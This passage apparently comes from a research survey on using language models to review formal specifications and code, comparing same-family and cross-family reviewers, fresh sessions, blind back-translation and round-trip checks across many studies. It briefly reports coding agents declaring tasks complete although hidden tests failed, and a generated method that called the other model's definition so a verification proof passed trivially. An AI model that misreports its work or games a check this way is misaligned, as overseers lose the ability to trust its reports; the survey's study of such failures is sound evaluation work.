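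Over five passes, Claude reported 13 conflicts. Two people assessed each one independently, discussed the cases they disagreed on, and confirmed five. In one of the five, a developer's software requests a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and will process the output automatically. Under one rule, the model should carry out such a task without comment, but under another it should point out false premises.

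Another of the five is less convincing. A parent whose conduct has put a child at risk asks the model for reassurance. One rule permits but does not require polite answers on sensitive personal subjects, and another forbids flattery. A model that declines to flatter the parent breaks neither rule. The study's definition requires that no response satisfy both rules, so this pair does not seem to qualify. Human confirmation is less decisive here than a failed test would be.

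The study can't measure a miss rate because nobody has a complete list of the document's conflicts. VeriSpec also compares only rules of equal authority, on the grounds that the document already specifies which rule takes precedence when their authority differs. The number of reported conflicts reached 13 only on the fifth and last pass, so more passes might have found more.

Less structured reviews did much worse. When the researchers put the whole document into a single prompt, Claude reported 16 conflicts. A coding agent with access to the whole document reported nine. The reviewers confirmed none of these, so both approaches missed all five of the confirmed conflicts despite having five attempts each. When the researchers gave Claude VeriSpec's groups of rules but did not require a supporting argument, it reported 221 conflicts, and the reviewers confirmed three.

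Consistency is also weaker than faithfulness, because two compatible rules can still misstate what OpenAI wants. Only OpenAI can say whether they do. Its developers responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions.

Xie and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used as a reviewer, produced findings similar to Claude's at a higher cost. This offers slight evidence about which reviewer to choose but little about correlated blind spots, because the comparison involves no author model whose misconceptions a reviewer could share.

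### What a comparison of families would need

None of these studies has the design needed to measure the effect of a shared family. Researchers would need faulty specifications written by models from at least two families, with the faults identified by tests, proofs or people. Reviewers from each family would then judge all the specifications. If sharing a family matters, reviewers should miss more of their own family's errors than reviewers from other families do, after adjusting for each reviewer's overall strictness.

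The studies do involve different pairings of author and reviewer, but comparing them with one another is misleading.

| Study | Author | Reviewer | Accepted specifications that were wrong | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | GPT-5.3-Codex | The same model | 14% | 26% |
| Wang and colleagues (*AuXSpec*) | Kimi-K3, from a DeepSeek plan | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.7% | Half or more |
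| Zhang and colleagues, own agent | GPT-5.2 agent | GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% | About 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Aristotle | Aristotle | GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% | 2 of 6 |

In the last column, reviewers appear to miss fewer errors when they share a family with the author, but the shared family may not be the reason. The tasks and the kinds of error also differed, the *AuXSpec* figure is a rough estimate, and Aristotle made too few errors for a reliable rate. The first study took its labels from tests, while the others took theirs partly or wholly from human readers.

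The earlier study of Lean translation comes closest to a crossed design. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro both judged translations by agents built on three different models, and each agent translated 400 statements.

| Model that the agent was built on | Accepted by GPT-5.2 | Accepted by Gemini-2.5-Pro | First count as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 248 | 291 | 85% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 263 | 307 | 86% |
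| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 271 | 315 | 86% |

The share in the last column is almost the same for all three agents. If each judge were lenient towards its own family, the share would be higher for the GPT-5.2 agent and lower for the Gemini agent. But the table counts acceptances and doesn't show which of them were mistakes. If only a few per cent of accepted translations are wrong, a judge could miss twice as many of its own family's errors and the totals would hardly change.

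*Beyond Compilation* includes one comparison of different reviewers on the same labelled errors. On Aristotle's six faulty translations, GPT-5.2 and Gemini missed two, while LeanScorer, a scoring method running on DeepSeek-V3, missed three. The reviewers differed in scoring method as well as model, and the comparison covers only one author. Six errors are also far too few to compare miss rates. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 26% from one of 35% would take about 400 labelled errors in each group.

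## Does a reviewer from another model family catch more?

Replacing a reviewer with a model from another family usually changes more than the family. Suppose GPT-5.5 has been reviewing its own drafts, and a team gives the job to Claude. If Claude catches more errors, this may be because it doesn't share GPT-5.5's misconceptions, or simply because it is the better programmer. If instead the drafts had no reviewer before Claude, a second look by GPT-5.5 might also have helped. Only the difference in misconceptions is a reason to choose a reviewer by its family.

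The experiments that vary the reviewer use code, technical documents, quiz questions and scientific papers, so for specifications they are indirect evidence. To separate strength from difference, an experiment needs at least two models that each review both their own work and the other's. Let m(R, A) be the share of author A's errors that reviewer R misses. For models X and Y, the average penalty for reviewing one's own work is:

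d = ½[m(X, X) − m(Y, X)] + ½[m(Y, Y) − m(X, Y)]

If X's miss rate is ten points lower than Y's, whoever wrote the draft, the brackets are −10 and +10, so d is zero. If the models are equally strong but each has a miss rate on its own errors ten points higher than the other model's rate on those same errors, both brackets are +10 and d is 10.

### Two coding models that review each other

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this two-by-two design with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model wrote programs for 116 medium and hard contest problems, and both models then reviewed each draft. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run anything, and returned a final program. Hidden tests determined which programs were correct.

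| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Most of the improvement in GPT-5.5's drafts came from having any review. The drafts gained 12.9 points when GPT-5.5 reviewed them itself and 18.1 when Claude did. The extra 5.2 points could come from Claude's greater strength or its different training.

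The formula gives a d of about 7.6 points, in the direction that correlated blind spots would produce. Claude left 7 of GPT-5.5's 33 wrong drafts unfixed and GPT-5.5 left 12, a difference of 15 points. If Claude were simply the stronger reviewer, it should also have done better on its own 10 wrong drafts, but each model left 7 of those unfixed. The estimate is fragile, because d would have moved by 5 points if GPT-5.5 had fixed one more or one fewer of Claude's drafts. Also, one of Claude's 26 fixes to GPT-5.5's drafts only removed formatting marks that had stopped the tests from reading the program.

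When GPT-5.5 broke correct programs, it was mostly by rewriting them. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. Each model broke the other's correct programs about twice as often as its own (12% against 7% for GPT-5.5, and 6% against 3% for Claude), although the counts are small. A specification reviewer that only raises objections can't break a faithful draft directly, but the author model may break it while revising to address a mistaken objection.

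### What a fresh session adds

The simplest change is to keep the same model and clear its conversation history. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews done this way with reviews in the original session and reviews by models from other developers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Song collected 900 reviews under ten set-ups, and a program matched the objections to the 150 planted errors.

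Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review finds with the share of its objections that match a planted error. Fresh sessions scored 28.6% and same-session reviews 27.1%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The fresh sessions found slightly fewer of the errors, 27.1% against 28.3%, but raised fewer unmatched objections. A repeat review in the same session scored lower, at 21.7%, and was the only set-up that differed significantly from a fresh session.

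These results weaken a claim in Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review*, that reviewing in a fresh session clearly beats reviewing in the original one. That advantage came from the first of three runs, in which fresh sessions scored 37.2% and same-session reviews scored 25.7%. In the other two runs, fresh sessions scored 25.0% and 23.7%.

The fresh sessions were at a disadvantage because they saw only the finished piece, not the original request. A specification reviewer would normally have the requirement. But when Song gave the request to a new Claude session, it scored even lower, at 23.8%. Clearing the history also had no visible effect on which errors Claude found. On average, a fresh review and a same-session review both found 60% of the errors that either one found, compared with 52% for two fresh reviews.

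The Claude reviews are the weakest part of the data. Song had no raw output for these 360 reviews, only files written by another Claude session. In one same-session run, 92% of the error descriptions appear word for word in the script that created the files, so that run may not contain genuine reviews. Song excluded it, along with 14 failed calls to other models. With these included, the same-session score falls to 24.5% and the fresh session's lead grows to about four points, which is still not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence for a fresh session is therefore inconclusive, and part of it depends on the doubtful run.

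### Stronger or just different?

Song's main result concerns pairs of reviews, and the table counts a planted error as found if either review found it. The last two rows exclude one piece, which had five errors, because a GPT-5.4 review of it failed.

| Pair of reviews | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in separate sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
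| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

Much of the mixed pair's 14-point lead over two Claude reviews may come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing model families. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Against two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair's lead shrinks to about 4 points, with an uncertainty range from 2 points behind to 10 points ahead.

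Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. Claude's first review found 56. A second Claude review added 8 to these, while GPT-5.4's review added 29, for a total of 85. If the two models had found errors independently, that total would have been about 96. The 85 came from the best pairing of runs, but even the worst mixed pair found 44.7% of the errors, slightly more than the best pair of Claude reviews.

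Two scoring problems could affect the comparison. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews were in English, but the matching program compared them with Korean descriptions, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct objections. The program could also credit a reviewer for pointing to the right line without identifying the error. Nobody checked its matches by hand.

A deeper problem is that Claude planted the errors on purpose, so they probably don't reflect its own misconceptions. A reviewer from a different family might help more, or less, with mistakes the author makes unknowingly.

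Song also reanalyzed an older dataset, ReaLMistake, which contains 649 faulty answers that GPT-4 and Llama 2 gave without being told to make errors. Compared with having the model that wrote the answer do both reviews, having Claude 3 Opus do one of them raised the share of faulty answers caught by only 0.5 percentage points (uncertainty range −1.2 to 2.2). These mistakes are more natural than the planted ones, but the models date from early 2024 or before.

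Reviewers differ so much in strength that choosing a weak one can cancel any benefit from diversity. In Song's experiment, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% of the planted errors per review when it had the original request, fewer than Claude found in a fresh session without the request. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 published scientific articles and had four models review them. The models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

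A reviewer from another family also has its own gaps in knowledge. Song classified 187 of the other families' 1,995 unmatched objections as products of the reviewer's own training. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature the author had used did not exist. A specification reviewer could likewise object to a valid library function that it has never seen.

### Would the stronger model do better alone?

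If a strong model improves a weak author's work, it may just be supplying answers it could have given without the draft. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested for this with 12 open-weight models in 48 pairs. The models in each pair reviewed each other's answers to questions in maths, general knowledge, code or reasoning, which gave 96 combinations of author and reviewer.

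Review by Qwen3-8B raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's maths answers by 33.2 points, but Qwen3-8B working alone was another 6.4 points more accurate. The reviewed answers were significantly better than the stronger model's own answers in only nine of the 96 combinations. In the Claude and GPT-5.5 experiment, Claude's review likewise raised GPT-5.5's drafts to 89.7%, but Claude alone reached 91.4%.

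The second model usually had something to contribute. On average, the weaker model in a pair could answer 7.5% of the questions correctly where the stronger one failed. Reviewers realized little of this potential because they tended to follow the draft. For example, one question asked how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 on its own. When it reviewed Llama's solution, it worked out the correct upper limit but copied the incomplete list and also answered 10.

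Reviewers often failed on questions they could solve alone. When the weaker model wrote a wrong answer to a question the stronger model could solve, the answer after the stronger model's review was right only 40% of the time. With the roles reversed, the figure was 17%. Telling the reviewer to commit to its own answer first did not help when the draft was already in the prompt. Reviewers kept more than 90% of their correct answers when they reviewed their own work, so the other model's draft misled them.

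A reviewer from another family may interpret a requirement correctly on its own but adopt the writing model's interpretation once it sees the draft specification, so its verdict may not be independent. When Zhang and Shrestha had both models answer separately and used a small statistical model to choose between the answers, accuracy was 2.7 to 4.2 points higher than with review, and the cost was lower.

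The models had at most 72 billion parameters, and nearly all the tests ran with extended reasoning switched off. In two maths tests with reasoning switched on, review still scored about three points lower than the reviewer working alone. Zhang and Shrestha did not test the largest commercial models or compare same-family pairs with cross-family pairs.

### Strict with others, lenient with itself

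*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which used mistakes that coding agents had not noticed in their own code. Ten agents worked through sequences of 20 programming requests, each of which built on the code the agent had left behind. Agents often reported a request as complete although hidden tests failed, and later requests built on the faulty code.

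For each of the ten models, the researchers collected 109 wrong implementations and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Each model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written the code, and could write and run tests. On average, their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The reviewers failed in opposite ways. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were much stricter but rejected nearly as much correct code as wrong code. GPT-6 Astra, for example, accepted 40.4% of the wrong implementations and 41.6% of the correct ones. Even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only 19% of pairs.

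These cases were hard because the authors had usually tested their code before submitting it, so the most obvious errors were gone. Models had also written the requests from the hidden tests, and no person had checked whether each request mentioned everything the tests required. A reviewer of specifications may do better when the requirements are clearer, as GPT-5.3-Codex did when it caught 74% of its own unfaithful Verus specifications.

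Every model reviewed its own code and every other model's, so the results also show how often models accept their own mistakes. Each GPT model accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of the other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. For most of the remaining models, the difference was small or absent, partly because they accepted nearly everything. According to the published figures, the acceptance rate across all ten models was on average 10 to 15 percentage points higher for a reviewer's own wrong code than for other models'. This average cancels out differences in how strict the reviewers were and how hard each author's errors were to catch.

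The GPT models also rejected less of their own correct code (14% to 34%) than of the other models' correct code (45% to 61%), so the previous result supports cross-family review less strongly than it first appears to. The table shows the effect for a user, using values from the middle of these ranges and assuming that a quarter of the implementations are wrong before review.

| | GPT model reviews its own code | GPT model reviews another model's code |
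|---|---|---|
| Wrong implementations accepted | 75% | 45% |
| Correct implementations rejected | 24% | 53% |
| Share of accepted implementations that are wrong | 25% | 24% |

Changing the reviewer greatly reduces the number of wrong implementations accepted, but it reduces the number of correct ones accepted by nearly the same proportion. The code that passes is therefore about as likely to be wrong as before. A reviewer that rejected code at random, at a suitable rate, would have much the same effect.

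A plausible explanation is that these models expect a program to be written the way they would write it. Their own code meets that expectation whether or not it is correct, and another model's code often doesn't. If so, a reviewer from another family will raise more objections, many of them about harmless differences. In a drafting loop, those objections may still help if they make the author state its reading of the requirement more clearly, but their number doesn't measure how many errors the reviewer has found.

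Cuadron and Gupta compare how lenient a model is towards its own code with how lenient it is towards code by all other models, including those from the same family. They do not say whether GPT-6 Astra is as lenient towards code by GPT-6.1 as towards its own, so the results don't show whether two different models from one family make a poor pairing.

### Two families with the same mistakes

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found no clear benefit from changing the model family of the auditor, which checks the evidence for a verdict. Replacing a 27-billion-parameter Qwen auditor with one from Google's Gemma family raised the number of correct verdicts from 156 to 164, a gain of 2.7 percentage points with an uncertainty range of −1.3 to 6.7.

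The new auditor, Gemma, was no more independent than Qwen. On claims that Qwen got wrong when it acted as the judge, 32 of the 59 verdicts certified with the Gemma auditor were also wrong, compared with 24 of 52 with the Qwen auditor. This is probably because Qwen and Gemma made similar mistakes. Their errors as judges overlapped more than those of any other pair of different models in the study.

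### Rules that some models don't know

Model families differ most clearly when catching an error requires prior knowledge of the rule it breaks. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) tested this with small sets of Python functions, each containing one planted bug. The reviewers received the code but no statement of what it should do, and each reviewed every function five times.

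Claude found all five bugs in the first set every time. They were familiar programming mistakes, such as an off-by-one error in pagination or a wrong leap-year rule. In the second set, the code was well formed but broke a convention from insurance, tax, aviation or finance. Claude always found three of these bugs, which left clues in the code, and found a fourth in four reviews out of five. It never caught the wrong interpolation method in a function for estimating interest rates. In all five reviews, it questioned whether the data were sorted but called the calculation correct.

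In the first attempt at the second set, comments in the code stated the conventions. Zietsman removed these comments because the reviewer could compare the code with them. In specification review, the requirement can likewise state such a rule, so the reviewer does not need to know it already.

The third experiment used five new functions and four reviewers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Amazon Q, which Amazon built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows in how many of five reviews each reviewer found the bug.

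| Rule that the code breaks | Claude | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the day in gas trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity charges | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 come from different developers but found and missed the same bugs, so using both would have caught no more than using one. Gemini would have added the fuel rule. Amazon Q and Claude, which are closely related, differed on two functions, but only because Amazon Q did worse. Asking the same reviewer again would rarely have helped, since nearly every count is 0 or 5.

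The fuel rule shows how such an error could pass through a specification review. International aviation rules require a final reserve of 30 minutes' flying time for jets and 45 minutes for piston aircraft. Suppose a requirement asks only for "the final reserve under international rules" and an author model writes this Dafny contract:

```
method reserve(is_jet: bool) returns (minutes: int)   // type of aircraft goes in, minutes come out
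  ensures minutes == (if is_jet then 45 else 30)      // postcondition: 45 for jets, 30 for piston aircraft
```

The two numbers are swapped. The mistake is easy to make because a larger aircraft might seem to need a larger reserve. In Zietsman's experiment, all five of Claude's reviews gave the swapped values as the official rule and declared the code correct. A reviewer that made the same mistake would approve this contract, while Gemini would probably flag it.

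None of the four models found the medical error in any of 20 reviews. The error involved the rule that a code for an external cause, such as a fall, can't be the main diagnosis. This rule is in published coding guidelines, so a larger panel might include a model that applies it. If a rule exists only in a company's internal documents, a reviewer from another family wouldn't help.

These examples illustrate how a missing rule leads to a missed error, but they can't show how often this happens. Zietsman chose the bugs to test the idea, each set has only five functions, and five reviews of one function are not five independent tests. Newer versions of the models have also been released since, and they may know more of the rules.

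### Eight families and the same omissions

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller et al., 2026) reports a much larger test, in scientific reviewing, of whether using many model families fills the gaps. Up to eight models, each from a different family, reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. Yet the combined reviews of all eight still left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses human reviewers had raised. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers', and a panel of eight models was equivalent to only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers.

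The researchers tried six remedies, including choosing more diverse models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None made the models' judgments independent while also improving the panel's scores. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), models that read one another's reviews gave more similar ratings, but the ratings came no closer to those of human reviewers.

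Not all of the missed weaknesses are errors by the models, because human reviewers raise some minor and mistaken objections. The main measure also gave the models no credit for problems that only they had noticed. In separate experiments, King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Models can therefore write better reviews than people and still leave out many of the same things as one another. A good review with a predictable gap may not be enough for a specification, where a single missing condition can make a proof misleading.

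### When another family is worth paying for

The choice of model depends on whether it will replace the current reviewer or work beside it. Suppose a team has 100 known errors by its author model, and the current reviewer catches 60 of them. Candidate P catches 75, including 17 that the current reviewer misses. Candidate Q catches only 50, but 25 of those are ones the current reviewer misses. P is the better replacement, but adding Q to the current reviewer would catch 85 errors in total, compared with 77 for adding P.

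| Arrangement | Errors missed with P | Errors missed with Q |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the current reviewer | 25 | 50 |
| Add to the current reviewer | 23 | 15 |

P is the better replacement for the current reviewer because it is stronger, but Q is the better addition because its strengths differ from the current reviewer's. The team also needs to count how many faithful specifications each candidate rejects, since a model that rejects every specification would catch all 100 errors.

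Adding a reviewer from another family is most likely to help when the new model is at least roughly as capable as the current reviewer and the requirements draw on specialized knowledge that only some models have. The reviewers should work separately, because a model that reads another's draft or verdict tends to follow it. If the budget allows only one reviewer, the evidence favours choosing the model that best distinguishes the author model's known errors from correct work, whatever its family. For errors that any careful reader could find, a second review by the same capable model may provide most of the benefit, as it did for GPT-5.5's programs.

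If no available model knows a rule, the team has to supply it. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result in AI Code Review* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios that compared the effect of changing the models with the effect of changing the evidence. When several models voted on the same evidence, they approved 62.9% of risky proposals. With independent sources, the figure was 22.9%. Changing the evidence had an effect of 40.9 points, compared with 11.3 for changing the models. For the medical example, this suggests giving the reviewer the coding guideline before adding a fifth model. For the fuel contract, it means writing "30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston aircraft" into the requirement, so that even a reviewer that would otherwise reverse the figures can detect a mismatch.

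## Can blind translation and mechanical checks replace a different reviewer?

A team with only one model family can still try to make its reviews independent. It can hide the requirement from the model that reads the specification, or have a program compare two formalizations. It can also use evidence that no model produced, such as a numerical calculation or a customer's worked example. The studies below use formal specifications or formal mathematical statements, so they are more direct evidence than the code reviews in the previous section.

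### A translator that never sees the requirement

Back-translation means putting a formal specification back into ordinary language so that a reviewer can compare it with the requirement. It is blind if the translator does not see the requirement. The tool that Amster and colleagues built, claimcheck, does this with two separate model calls. For the faulty `remove_front` contract, which drops the last element instead of the first, the steps went as follows:

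1. A translator model received the contract, without the requirement or the method's body, and wrote that the result contains every element of the array except the last.
2. A judge model received the requirement and this description, without the contract, and objected that the requirement removes the first element.

A reviewer who has just read "removes the front element" may expect the contract to do that and skim over the slice, but the translator hasn't seen that phrase. In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 translated and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged, so both models came from the same family.

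The test set has 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text: 362 Dafny contracts and 2,872 theorem statements in the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The faulty pairs are altered versions of correct ones, for example with a theorem negated or a number changed. Of the 1,854 faithful pairs, 1,029 contain a harmless edit, such as a double negation, so that a judge can't do well just by spotting signs of editing.

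Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that a method accepts and the percentage of faulty pairs that it rejects. In the single-call method, the model sees the requirement and the formal text together. It also gets the same list of harmless rewrites and common errors as the judge in the two-step method, so the list does not explain the difference in scores between the two methods.

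| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single call | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Blind translation, then Sonnet | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, single call | 95.6 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 95.6 |
| Blind translation, then Gemini, which also sees the formal text | 95.2 | 96.1 | 92.8 | 95.3 |

Blind translation raised Sonnet's score by 4.2 to 6.0 points. Replacing Sonnet with Gemini in the single call raised the score by 6.7 to 12.4 points, and adding a blind translation to Gemini's review then changed it by less than a point. Gemini might have gained slightly more from a fully blind version, since Sonnet scored 1.4 to 4.5 points lower when it saw the formal text along with the translation. The translation helped a weak judge far more, raising DeepSeek-V4-Pro with its reasoning switched off from 55 to 82 on Lean.

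On this test, a stronger judge helped more than a blind translation. Gemini's lead probably has little to do with its model family, because the errors were deliberate edits rather than misconceptions that Claude models share.

Most of Sonnet's gain came from accepting more faithful pairs. On Dafny, the share of faulty pairs it accepted fell from 7.7% to 5.5%, but on Lean it rose from 4.1% to 11.6%. Lean was the only proof assistant for which the faulty statements included small changes such as < in place of ≤, and a translation into English can easily lose such changes. A team worried mainly about false acceptances would have done better on Lean with the single call.

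When Amster and colleagues showed the translator the requirement instead of hiding it, the tool caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty pairs. A translator that knows what a contract should do apparently tends to describe that rather than what the contract does, much as a reviewer tends to follow a draft it has seen.

None of this tests shared misconceptions. In Isabelle, 92% of the faulty statements were negations of correct ones, as were 83% in Rocq, and no author model would write those by misunderstanding a requirement. A better example of a shared misconception is the earlier contract that allows only 2 to 9 for a rating "between 1 and 10". An accurate translator will report that a rating is valid if it is greater than 1 and less than 10. The judge must still decide what "between" means, and if it reads the word as the author did, it will approve the contract.

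The translator can also share the author's misconception about the formal language. If both group the earlier Lean clause `i < n → A ↔ B` in the same wrong way, the translation will describe what the author intended, and the judge will not find the error.

### Back-translation on errors that models made

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared back-translation with a direct judge on Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled. Back-translation appeared to do much worse, with an F1 score of 0.65 against the judge's 0.85. F1 combines the share of accepted statements that are faithful with the share of faithful statements that the method accepts.

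The score doesn't show the trade-off between accepting faithful statements and rejecting unfaithful ones. The direct judge accepted every faithful statement, but 27% of the statements it accepted were unfaithful. Back-translation accepted only half of the faithful statements, but only 7% of those it accepted were unfaithful. For every 100 faithful statements in the sample, the direct judge accepted about 37 unfaithful ones and back-translation about four. If false acceptances are the main concern, back-translation did better, but it would send half of the faithful drafts back for revision.

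This is the opposite of what happened with claimcheck, where the translation mostly reduced false alarms. The judges' instructions may explain the difference. Claimcheck's original instructions to its judge were to be strict and to flag a mismatch when in doubt. For the experiment, its makers replaced that wording with a list of differences to ignore. The balance between missed errors and false alarms may therefore depend as much on the instructions as on the translation.

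Whether a blind translation exposes an error can depend on the translator's wording. Yu and colleagues describe a problem about the sum of the first n terms of a sequence numbered from 1, where the Lean statement instead adds terms 0 to n − 1. Translating the Lean statement as "the sum of the first n terms" would hide the error, while "the sum of terms 0 to n − 1" would expose it.

LeanScorer, the best method in the comparison with an F1 score of 0.92, splits the problem into its conditions and conclusion, compares each with the Lean text, and rejects the statement if any part has a serious mismatch. It does not use back-translation, so checking a requirement piece by piece may focus a judge's attention as effectively as hiding the requirement does.

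Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, combined blind translation with a judge from a different model family. A DeepSeek model judged formalized textbook statements directly. The same model also translated the statements back into English, and the researchers had an OpenAI model judge the translations to avoid correlated blind spots. In a combinatorics textbook with more than 1,300 statements, the DeepSeek judge objected to 18% and the OpenAI judge to 19%. The two gave the same verdict on 78.4% of the statements.

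The researchers find this agreement reassuring, but two methods that objected at random at those rates would agree on about 70% of the statements. The published figures imply that both objected to only about 8% of them, so fewer than half of each method's objections were shared. Nobody checked whether the objections raised by only one method were right. The study also changed the model family and the method together, so it cannot separate their effects.

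### Translating there and back

A program can compare two formal texts, whereas comparing two English texts takes a judge. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett had a model formalize a rule, translate the formula back into English without seeing the rule, and formalize that translation. An SMT solver, which determines whether logical formulas can be true together, then looked for a situation in which one formula was true and the other false. If there was none, the rule passed.

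The check has a serious gap, which the rating example makes visible:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Requirement | "between 1 and 10", including both ends |
| First formalization | 1 < r < 10 |
| Back-translation | "r is greater than 1 and less than 10" |
| Second formalization | 1 < r < 10 |

The error passes the check because the two formulas match. Accurate translation preserves the first formula's meaning whether or not that formula is faithful, so a match shows only that the later steps preserved the meaning. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an omission in both formulas goes unnoticed.

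A mismatch can still point to an error in the first formalization, but only indirectly. A rule that is hard to express may cause trouble at every step. A translator may also turn an odd formula into a sensible English sentence, and formalizing that sentence then gives a different formula. The check then finds the error only because the translation was inaccurate.

The evidence for the method is modest. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each formalized up to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, and 258 of the 453 results passed at first. One of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formalizations without knowing which had passed. One of the 14 that had passed contained a small error, as did three of the 11 that had failed, so the other eight failures were false alarms. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

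When a rule failed, a model identified the faulty step and redid it, for up to three rounds, which raised the number of passes from 258 to 378. To measure faithfulness separately, the researchers used a small language model that estimates whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. They counted a rule as drifted if its back-translation seemed to contradict it or be unrelated to it. According to their published counts, the number of drifted rules fell only from 86 to 80. The measure is noisy and may have missed real improvements, but the repairs seem to have improved the formulas' agreement with each other much more than their agreement with the law.

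Having a second model family diagnose the failures improved the repairs. GPT-5.2 attributed most of its own failures to the first formalization, and when Claude took over the diagnosis, passes rose from 184 to 208 of 226. But much of GPT-5.2's bias came from an instruction to examine the steps in order. Without that instruction, it attributed 9% of the traffic-rule failures to the first step instead of 84%. The researchers did not repeat the repairs with the new instructions, so a better prompt might have helped as much as the second family did.

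### Reading the requirement twice

Formalizing the original requirement twice closes part of this gap, because the model interprets the wording afresh the second time. Like a review in a fresh session, this helps only if the misreading was partly due to chance. Using a program to compare the two formulas avoids errors of judgment in the comparison, but it doesn't catch a misreading that the model makes consistently.

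The two attempts must also start from the original text. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested this with entry criteria for clinical trials, such as limits on age or weight. One model wrote a Dafny definition of an eligible patient, and another wrote a method for deciding eligibility. Dafny then checked whether the definition and the method always gave the same answer.

In a first version, both models received the same list of conditions extracted from the text. They agreed on 50 of 52 documents. Their agreement is weak evidence of correctness, because if the list had "over 18" where the document had "18 or over", both models would copy the mistake. The equivalence proofs in *AuXSpec* missed nine faulty specifications for the same reason.

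In the next version, each model read the raw text. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the two results agreed on 54 of 91 documents (59.3%). In 24 cases, the results had incompatible limits for the same quantity, and in 13, one lacked conditions that the other included. Agreement fell from 79% for documents with one to three conditions to 15% for those with eight or more, although only 13 documents had that many. One role was told to read literally and the other to infer what the doctors meant, so some of the disagreement may come from the instructions rather than from chance differences in reading.

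Models that agree more often are not necessarily more accurate. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed on just 34.4% of the documents, but they did not necessarily read the criteria worse than GPT-4.1-mini. A model that always turns "18 or over" into "over 18" will agree with itself every time and disagree with any model that reads the phrase correctly. Maji had no correct answers to compare the results with, so the study cannot show which were right.

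Agreement can be meaningless. In one case, the method called the other model's definition instead of computing eligibility itself. Dafny accepted the proof because any definition agrees with itself. A separate search of the code for such calls exposed the shortcut.

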